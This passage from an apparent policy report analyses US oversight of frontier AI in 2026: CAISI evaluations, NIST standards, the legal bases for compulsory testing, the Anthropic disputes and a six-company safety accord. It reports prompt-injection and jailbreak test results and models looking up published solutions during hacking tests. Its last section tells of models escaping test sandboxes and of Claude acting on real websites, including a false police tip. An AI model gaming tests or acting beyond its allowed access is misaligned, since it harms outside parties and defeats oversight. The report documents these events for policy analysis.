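The developer didn't need an order to act on that finding, because it had an obvious interest in a secure product. A voluntary arrangement would be less reliable if the finding were that a model is too good at hacking and there were no flaw to fix.

### Published results

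CAISI and its predecessor have published some results with numbers.

| Published | What the testers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on hacking exercises | The model solved 32.5%; the best comparison model solved 35% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, on 40 public hacking exercises | The model solved 45%; the best comparison model solved 35% |
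| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as an agent, against malicious instructions hidden in the data it read | The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time; the strongest new attack worked 81% of the time |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek's R1-0528, on plainly malicious requests combined with a common method of getting round safeguards | The model complied with 94%; American comparison models complied with 8% |

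The institute ran the first two evaluations with its British counterpart before the models' release. It published the results afterwards, so outsiders could not use them to judge whether the developer should release the model.

Chance can also have a large effect on the results of small tests. On 40 exercises, 45% is 18 correct solutions and 35% is 14. If the exercises are a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error is about 8 points for each percentage and about 11 points for the difference between two independent scores. The 10-point lead could therefore easily be luck, although the uncertainty is somewhat smaller because the models took the same exercises. The differences in the hidden-instructions and DeepSeek results are much larger. The hidden-instructions result also suggests that developers should be careful about reassuring results, because the model looked fairly safe until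 testers tried harder.

The DeepSeek evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may still be right, but CAISI would be more convincing as a neutral tester if it published equally detailed results for new American models. The Wilson Center's review in August 2026 could cite only evaluations of Chinese models.

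CAISI has not published most of the 40-odd evaluations it had completed by May 2026. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has reportedly told CAISI to stop releasing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security. This claim comes from *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, an article on the investment website Value The Markets. It is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the administration's handling of the August framework.

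The centre is also small for the work it has taken on. Congress allotted the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024, whereas Britain started its own programme with £100 million. Testing a frontier model takes expensive computing time and specialists whom the developers would also like to hire. CAISI can borrow expertise from other agencies, but the borrowed staff have their own agencies' work to do. The institute set up a task force for this purpose in November 2024 with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others.

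### NIST's standards for frontier AI

Besides testing models, CAISI writes guidance that other testers and developers can use. The institute's first major draft for frontier developers, NIST AI 800-1, advised them to estimate how someone might misuse a planned model, protect the weights from theft, and delay release until they had adequately managed the risk of misuse. NIST took public comments and issued a second draft in January 2025, days before Biden left office.

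Under Trump, the emphasis moved towards measurement and the security of AI agents. In January 2026, CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models with automated benchmarks. It covers how to choose a benchmark that matches the question, run the test, and report the result with its uncertainty. A company that followed it would not present a 10-point lead on 40 exercises as clear evidence that its model is better.

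CAISI also asked the public that month how to secure AI agents, and in February it began an initiative on standards for them. Many of the problems are practical. For example, a bank that receives an instruction from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what the customer has authorised it to do. Industry has strong reasons to want common answers to such questions, so voluntary standards may work well here.

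None of these documents sets a level of capability at which a developer must delay a release or ask the government for approval, but they could help someone else set one. An agency that wanted to require testing in a contract could refer to NIST's method instead of inventing its own, much as the Defense Department did with the guide to contractors' security. As of mid-2026, agencies had added contract requirements for political neutrality, although no agreed test for it exists. They had no comparable government-wide contract term for dangerous capabilities, for which CAISI has been developing tests since 2024.

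### Classified tests compared with public standards

The NSA's benchmark determines whether a particular model is covered, while NIST's standards describe methods that anyone can apply. The two can still be compared as ways for a government to assess frontier AI.

| | Classified NSA benchmark | Public NIST standards |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Real cyber operations and intelligence about foreign attackers | Measurement and standard-setting, with contributions from companies and researchers |
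| Secrecy | The process and threshold are secret; officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Drafts and final texts are public |
| Openness to challenge | The order has no procedure for contesting a designation | Anyone can comment on a draft or criticise the method |
| Usefulness to developers | Can reveal dangers that a company would miss, but is hard to prepare for | Helps a company plan and test, but gives no verdict on its model |

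Classified tests are harder to cheat on than public ones. If a benchmark is public, its answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model then scores well without having the ability being tested. CAISI has reported that models taking hacking tests sometimes looked up published solutions online. A classified test can also include unpatched flaws or methods that foreign attackers use, which no agency could safely publish.

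The disadvantage is that mistakes are harder to find. Testers can easily underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or too little time. When CAISI publishes its method, an outside researcher can notice the error and repeat the test. If the NSA made the same mistake, a dangerous model could be left out of the early-access process, and the developer might have no reason to complain. If the NSA overestimated a model, the developer would have a reason to object but might not know enough about the test to explain what was wrong.

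The Federation of American Scientists compares its proposal for independent assessors to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. Under FedRAMP, assessors generally check a company's security against controls from a NIST catalogue, and federal officials make the final decision. This lets someone outside the deciding agency find errors without making secrets public. The federation accepts that its proposal would take time and money, but considers this manageable. Time may be the greater difficulty, since the government has at most 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it.

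Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, would rather give the job to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted by Nolan). Civilian control would make the work easier for Congress and the public to follow, but would not guarantee that they could. CAISI, a civilian body inside a standards agency, has not published most of its evaluations. Requiring publication would probably increase openness more than moving the tests to another department.

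Developers have the most to gain if the government publishes the kinds of ability it measures, its scoring method and its appeals procedure, but classifies the test tasks, much as an examination board publishes its syllabus and keeps the questions secret. Companies could then run their own tests months before the official one, when the model is easier to change.

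## What can a president require of developers without Congress?

Trump could try to make the early access in Executive Order 14409 compulsory by signing another order. The licensing clause in Executive Order 14409 limits only section 3 of that order, so it would not prevent this. But a developer could challenge the new requirement in court, where the government would have to show that the president had the power to impose it.

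### The steel mills case

Judges still use *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* to decide what a president can do without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running through a threatened strike. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power when it rewrote labour law in 1947. The Defense Production Act of 1950 had a procedure for taking over property, but the government thought it too cumbersome for the emergency. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had exceeded his power.

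Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on more than the main one. He divided presidential actions into three categories:

- Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president then has the office's own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate, and a challenger has a heavy burden.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
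- Congress has expressly or implicitly opposed the action. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the action survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Suppose an executive order forbade developers to release a covered frontier model outside the company until federal testers had had access to it for 30 days. The order would contain two commands, to give access and to wait, and a statute might support one without the other. The government would need a statute, because an order based only on the Constitution would almost certainly fail. It would fall at best into the "twilight zone", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, and Truman lost the steel seizure case even though the country was fighting the Korean War.

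### How judges read old statutes

Congress wrote none of the statutes a president would likely rely on with language models in mind, so much depends on how broadly judges read them. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an official. For example, the Defense Production Act refers to what the president "deems necessary or appropriate".

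A developer would also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over power stations. A compulsory month's wait for every leading AI model would probably count as a major question, because companies have invested so much in being first. The government would answer that the order concerns national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy, where Congress often means to give presidents wide discretion.

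The agencies that carried out the order would also have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public comment on most binding rules and lets a court set a rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency cannot explain it. The act has exceptions for military and foreign affairs functions, and the export-control statute exempts the Commerce Department from most of the act. An administration that wants to act quickly therefore has a reason to prefer export controls, whether or not they suit the problem.

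### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is in force as of early December 2026, but most of it expires on December 11 unless Congress acts. Those provisions were due to lapse on September 30, but a stopgap spending bill extended them (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A few sections of the Act have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One of them lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies.

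Title I of the act lets the government require companies to accept certain contracts and perform them before other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII includes the power to demand information, which Biden's 2023 order used to impose its reporting duty. That power covers reports, records, sworn testimony and inspection of "premises or property". As written, it lasts for two years after the rest of the act expires.

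Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. In October 2026 the Energy Department put $42 million of Defense Production Act funds towards a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). It had earlier set aside up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. These projects show how much an administration thinks the act allows, but they are weak precedents for forcing companies to act, because the companies involved wanted the money.

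The administration has also threatened to use the act against an AI developer. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke it to make the company drop its limits on military use of Claude, or else label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security. Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the act.

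The information power is the better starting point for compulsory testing. The Commerce Department could demand a developer's own test results, as it did in 2024, and could argue that a model is property that officials may inspect. A developer would reply that inspecting a company's property does not include running thousands of hacking exercises on it, and that the power exists to help administer the act, not to supervise product safety. The demand for results would probably survive a legal challenge. A demand for direct access to the model would have closer to an even chance, and the government would have a stronger case if it tied the tests to something the armed forces planned to buy.

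The government could also use Title I of the Defense Production Act to order a testing service from the developer and give that order priority. This might give officials access to the model first, but it would not make other customers wait. A steel mill that fills the army's order first has less steel for everyone else, but a developer with enough computing power can serve the NSA and the public at the same time. It could therefore obey a priority order and still release the model the same day.

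To keep the model off the market for 30 days, the government would have to use the Defense Production Act's power to allocate materials and services. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists the findings a president must make. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and the government must be unable to meet its needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market. (The research service describes these findings as a condition for all of Title I, but the act's text attaches them to controls on general civilian distribution.) The 30-day wait would probably fail the scarcity requirement because, although chips may be scarce, a finished model's owner can copy it.

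Congress may narrow Title I further. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency investigate, regulate or prohibit certain transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden relied on the act to propose reporting requirements for cloud companies and, in a 2023 order, to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies.

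In February 2026, the Supreme Court limited the act, ruling 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. The ruling has limited bearing on a testing order because it concerned a power to raise money. The act expressly mentions prohibiting transactions, and presidents have used it to do so for decades.

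A testing order would have more difficulty meeting the requirement of a foreign interest. The government could forbid a developer to sell a new model to customers in China, or perhaps to any foreigner, until the tests were over. But releasing the model to a bank in Ohio may involve no foreign interest. The declared threat would also have to come from abroad, and the danger of an American company's model in American hands doesn't fit that description well.

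The act also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, under a provision called the Berman Amendment. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer would argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. Partly for this reason, the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the emergency act an even weaker basis than export controls for restricting who can use a model.

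### Export controls

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic is the closest the government has come to a compulsory hold on a released model. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let officials privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters are fairly common for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Anthropic letter was far broader, covering every foreign national in any country, including the United States. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement of that kind.

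The move also involved little formal process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, after 18 days.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the letter was lawful. Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote three days after it that the authority was at least plausible, and he separated three things that the government might be controlling:

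- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But when customers use a model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them affects mainly foreign employees.
- Some outputs might count as controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and those include certain tools for cyberattacks.
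- Access to the running model is the hardest case. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to some remote access.

The Harvard essay argues that letting someone use a model probably doesn't "release" its technology. A user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code. BIS itself explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government on this point than the essay. He now works at Anthropic, according to the author note on his podcast with Frazier and Ball.

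The government's best reply is that a rival with enough access can copy the model through distillation. The Harvard essay counters with the rules for ordinary programs. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet showing object code to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distilling AI models is an established commercial practice, and Anthropic itself has complained about it.

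The essay also points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to all foreigners. Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that a model's outputs are informational materials. The government has since lifted the restriction, so the case may end without settling the question.

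Suppose the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to use a covered frontier model, and granted licences only after 30 days of testing. A developer could still legally release the model to Americans on the first day, but one that had Anthropic's trouble sorting users by nationality would have to make everyone wait. Export control therefore comes closest of all the statutes to a general hold on release. A court that accepted the Harvard essay's reading would strike the rule down as applied to remote users but leave the control on sending weights abroad. That seems the most likely outcome after *Loper Bright*, although courts are cautious about overruling national security decisions. Any ruling would also come long after the 30 days had ended.

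The outputs argument would be a poor basis for a rule about timing. Just Security has noted that frontier models can likely generate controlled technical information, such as code for a missile's guidance system, but that export rules are designed for discrete transfers of known information. A developer applying for a licence could not list everything its model might later generate.

### Procurement law and the Anthropic cases

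A president has the most freedom when the government is the customer. A 1949 statute lets presidents set policies for economical and efficient federal purchasing, and contracts already include terms on political neutrality. A contract term requiring 30 days of testing before an agency bought a model would very likely survive a legal challenge, because any careful buyer might ask for the same.

The government would have a weaker legal case if it required suppliers to submit every model they made, including models the government never planned to buy. Biden used the 1949 statute to require federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against Covid, and several appeals courts blocked the mandate because it had too little to do with efficient purchasing. Judges could take the same view of a rule that used contracts to regulate the consumer market. The rule would also have no effect on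 a developer willing to give up federal business.

Losing federal business can be expensive, though, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is testing how far the government can go in excluding a supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the sequence of events from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept them, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

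The department used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, so there are two court cases. One statute applies specifically to defence purchasing, and a company can challenge a decision under it in a federal trial court. The other is a 2018 law on supply-chain security, under which an excluded company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

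Anthropic won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the defence statute, along with related directives. President Trump and Hegseth had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from any business with the company. Lin called the record behind these actions "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing a critic. She also thought the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic after the designation was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

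The government had already backed away from the broadest version of the ban. Its lawyers told Lin's court that the label did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They even accepted that a contractor could use Claude under a general licence to help write software for a military system, unless the department separately forbade it.

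Four weeks after Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit decided 2–1 for the government on the other designation, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude presented a security risk in the department's systems. They held that Hegseth had violated neither the 2018 law nor the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility (Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

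The two rulings conflict only in part, because the statutes define the risk differently. The defence statute refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", a term that poorly describes an American company negotiating a contract, while the 2018 law refers to "any person". But the courts do disagree about how much to trust the government's account of its motives, which matters more for other developers. If judges accept that account whenever an official invokes security, a company risks exclusion for refusing almost any contract term.

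On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). At the earlier hearing, its lawyer had pointed out that a department unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

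Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that courts should review security claims but thought Lin gave too little weight to the military's position. If a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product, commanders can't be sure the product will work when they need it. This is a strong reason to choose another supplier but a weaker reason to label the company a risk, since the department could have ended the contract without doing so.

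Anthropic's case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to hear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies in almost any industry for "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Congress set up the FTC as an independent agency, but in February 2025 Trump ordered such agencies to submit significant regulatory actions to the White House and to follow the president's interpretation of the law.

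The FTC has used its powers on AI companies for several years. It began investigating OpenAI in 2023, and in 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots. In October 2026 it confirmed a wider inquiry. CBS News reported that this inquiry had begun that summer and reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told Axios that it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

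These FTC demands are compulsory, unlike anything in Executive Order 14409. A company that refuses can face a court order to comply. The FTC can therefore obtain documents about a model's failures that the NSA can only request, although the FTC's purpose has to be consumer protection.

The Federal Trade Commission could not easily require the whole industry to test models for 30 days. To write a general rule against an unfair practice, it must show that the practice is widespread and follow a procedure so slow that the commission has seldom used it. It could instead sue a developer for releasing a model without reasonable testing. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the commission bring a similar case against the hotel company Wyndham, whose weak computer security had exposed customers' data. Three years later another appeals court threw out an order against a medical laboratory, LabMD, because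 it demanded "reasonable" security without specifying what that meant. An order specifying 30 days of testing would avoid this problem, but the commission would first have to prove that the developer had broken the law.

Settlements are the more realistic route. Companies often settle with the FTC by accepting years of outside assessments, so Anthropic or OpenAI might agree to a fixed testing period to end an FTC inquiry. The commission could also act against a developer for deceiving customers if it advertised that federal testers examined every model for 30 days and then skipped the tests. A voluntary commitment can become enforceable this way only if the company makes it publicly and in fairly definite terms.

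### Code, answers and the First Amendment

Even if a statute authorized the order, a developer could argue that the order violated its freedom of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licence was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the court never issued a new decision. Other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be speech, but have let the government regulate what the code does when someone runs it.

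Scholars disagree on whether the same protection extends to a model's answers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects them, partly because people have a right to receive information as well as to speak. Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that it does not, because no person intends to communicate the particular words a model generates. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

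The 30-day wait is more vulnerable to this argument than the access requirement, since letting an official test a product does not stop anyone from speaking. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films, which imposed a comparable delay. It held that a censor must decide quickly, within a fixed time, and must go to court to block a film. A 30-day testing period has a fixed limit, but 30 days is a long time to delay speech, and the example includes no court review. The government would answer that it was regulating a hacking tool, not an opinion. It might well win on a closed model that had passed a cyber threshold. It would have a harder case against a researcher who, like Bernstein, wanted to publish their work, in this case a model's weights and code.

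### Where compulsory testing would most likely stand or fall

| Legal basis | 30 days of access for testers | No release until the 30 days end |
|---|---|---|
| The president's constitutional authority alone | Almost certainly falls | Almost certainly falls |
| Defense Production Act | Demand for test results probably stands; direct access uncertain | Probably falls: a finished model is not scarce |
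| Emergency economic powers | Possible only where there is a foreign interest | Falls for releases to Americans |
| Export controls | Possible as a condition of a licence | Probably stands for exporting weights; probably falls for remote use |
| Procurement law | Stands for models the government buys | Stands as a term of sale; probably falls as a rule for all of a supplier's models |
| FTC | Possible in a settlement with one company | No quick way to impose it on everyone |

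These are estimates, and no court has ruled on such an order. They suggest that a president can probably get a good deal of information without Congress, and can set terms for the government's suppliers, but can't reliably make the whole industry wait. A president could combine several statutes to try to impose a delay and leave the companies to sue. Few might sue, because a lawsuit can take longer than the delay it challenges and the government is also a customer. Officials may therefore find it easier not to issue an order at all.

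### Government by informal request

After Trump called off the May signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in "AI Governance by Phone Call" that the industry had not escaped government involvement. Officials would still want access to powerful models, they wrote, and without an order would get it through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. They quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called this system "opaque and essentially lawless".

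They also predicted that large companies would hesitate to adopt new models that nobody had checked, so the absence of rules could slow the spread of AI. After a serious AI-enabled attack, they expected a White House under pressure to improvise something harsher than the order it had shelved. They concluded that lasting stability would have to come from Congress.

Some of this happened within three weeks. Trump signed the order on June 2, but officials still tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its new models, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The export letter followed. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, attributed the decision partly to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Officials had improvised, as Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted, even though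 no major attack had occurred and the order they supported was already in force.

The NSA's reported request about cryptography is a clearer test of what a president can require without Congress. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the US government before announcing the findings. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

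The request fits most of their description. It became public through a newspaper, and no published document sets out its terms, legal basis or end date. No general statute lets the NSA stop private research into cryptography. The government can put a secrecy order on a patent application, and export controls may cover some technical information, but neither lets it halt research inside an American company.

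But the episode also shows a weakness in their argument. They expected an order to replace back-channel dealings, and by December the order had been in force for six months. It covers access to models before release, so it does not help when the sensitive thing is a result that a model has already produced. An order reduces improvisation only for problems its drafters foresaw, and this problem arose from research, before either company had released the model involved.

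There is a serious case for the informal approach. A public, formal order to stop studying a particular kind of encryption could show attackers where to look. A phone call is also faster than a rulemaking, and the company can refuse. The companies seem to have kept some freedom, since their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) announced new safeguards and restrictions on access to the findings, but no pause. The NSA also has a precedent. In the early 1980s, after a quarrel with academics over publishing research on codes, it set up a voluntary system for reviewing their papers before publication.

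However, the terms of that older system were known, and researchers could debate them openly. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disputes the need for a pause. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

A company's freedom to refuse a request depends on what officials can do to it afterwards. The government issued an order against Anthropic after it rejected Hegseth's contract terms, and another after it refused the request to pause its models. The administration could cite other reasons for both orders, but another developer could reasonably conclude that refusing is risky. Rasser, who criticises both emergency export controls and "closed-door pressure", argues that the government needs a standard way to evaluate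 security risks, and remedies proportionate to them.

The Constitution offers some protection against orders disguised as requests. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, that officials may try to persuade a company but may not use threats of government action to punish or suppress speech. A developer would have to show that a request carried such a threat and be willing to sue an agency it works with. Outsiders, such as a university that loses access to a model, have even less chance of succeeding. In another 2024 case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court rejected a suit over officials' alleged pressure on social media companies to remove posts, because the plaintiffs could not show that pressure, rather than the companies' own judgement, had caused the removals.

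## What did the September 2026 accord and the AI task force add?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had reached beyond the computers they were being tested on. Executive Order 14409 did not address this problem well, because it lets officials examine a model shortly before release, and a developer's own tests can go wrong long before then. In the autumn, the White House added a pledge by six companies and a task force to follow up on it.

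### Models that reached outside systems

Developers try to test a model's hacking skills in an isolated environment, where it can do no harm. If the isolation fails, the model may gain access to an unrelated organisation's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed such incidents by August 6, when Infosecurity Magazine reported that Meta had too. Anthropic disclosed another around September 10, bringing its total to four, according to Mascellino. A company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents, so a higher count does not mean that Anthropic's models are the most dangerous.

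The incident with the largest consequences was a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the hack set off the safety push that led to the Accord. It also led to a class action in a California court, in which the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's computer fraud law and argue that the company is responsible even though the model acted autonomously. On the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned about security months before the hack and that executives had dismissed the warnings.

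On October 9, after the Accord, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam but called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

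Anthropic had already told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" because it was unclear which laws apply when a model causes harm. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies, which decide what to look for and when to report what they find.

### What the six companies promised

On September 29, after a meeting at the White House, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". This is the text of the Accord. Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social, as one page of commitments and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording, under which each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have "four layers of controls and audits":

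1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also make sure that its models do not hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** The company gives a team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
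3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices as models improve. The document ends, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories committed to the steps whether or not they are codified.

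The Accord fills several gaps in Executive Order 14409. It covers biological and chemical threats and models that misbehave in training, and it gives outside evaluators a role.

The order at least lets officials examine a model if the developer agrees, whereas all reports under the Accord go to the company's own board. A developer that found during training that a model was deceiving its testers could fully comply with the Accord without telling anyone in government. The Accord also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold back a release.

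The accord does not slow AI development either. In the weeks before the meeting, several developers had called for slower frontier development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was the most insistent. Basu summed up the terms they signed as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

The events at OpenAI are probably the best argument for the Accord's design. If staff report a security problem only through management, the warning may go no further than executives who want to move faster. A checking team that reports to independent directors can take the warning to them as well. Directors can also ignore warnings, so this might not have changed the outcome at OpenAI, but more people with the power to act would have known about the problem.

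### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference that day.

Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own models, are the most obvious companies missing from the Accord. Microsoft's absence probably doesn't reflect hostility to outside evaluation. Less than two weeks earlier, an open letter had welcomed frontier companies' calls to bring in outside evaluators, and it cited a post by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among others. The Accord also doesn't cover Chinese developers or any smaller American company that might reach the frontier next year.

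Nvidia accepted the same terms as the others, although the commitments concern companies that train and deploy frontier models.

### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the administration announced no way to enforce it. Asked about oversight, Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. If that were true, the external audit in the document he had just signed would be pointless. His claim also seems hard to reconcile with the work of CAISI, whose testers had been examining frontier models for two years.

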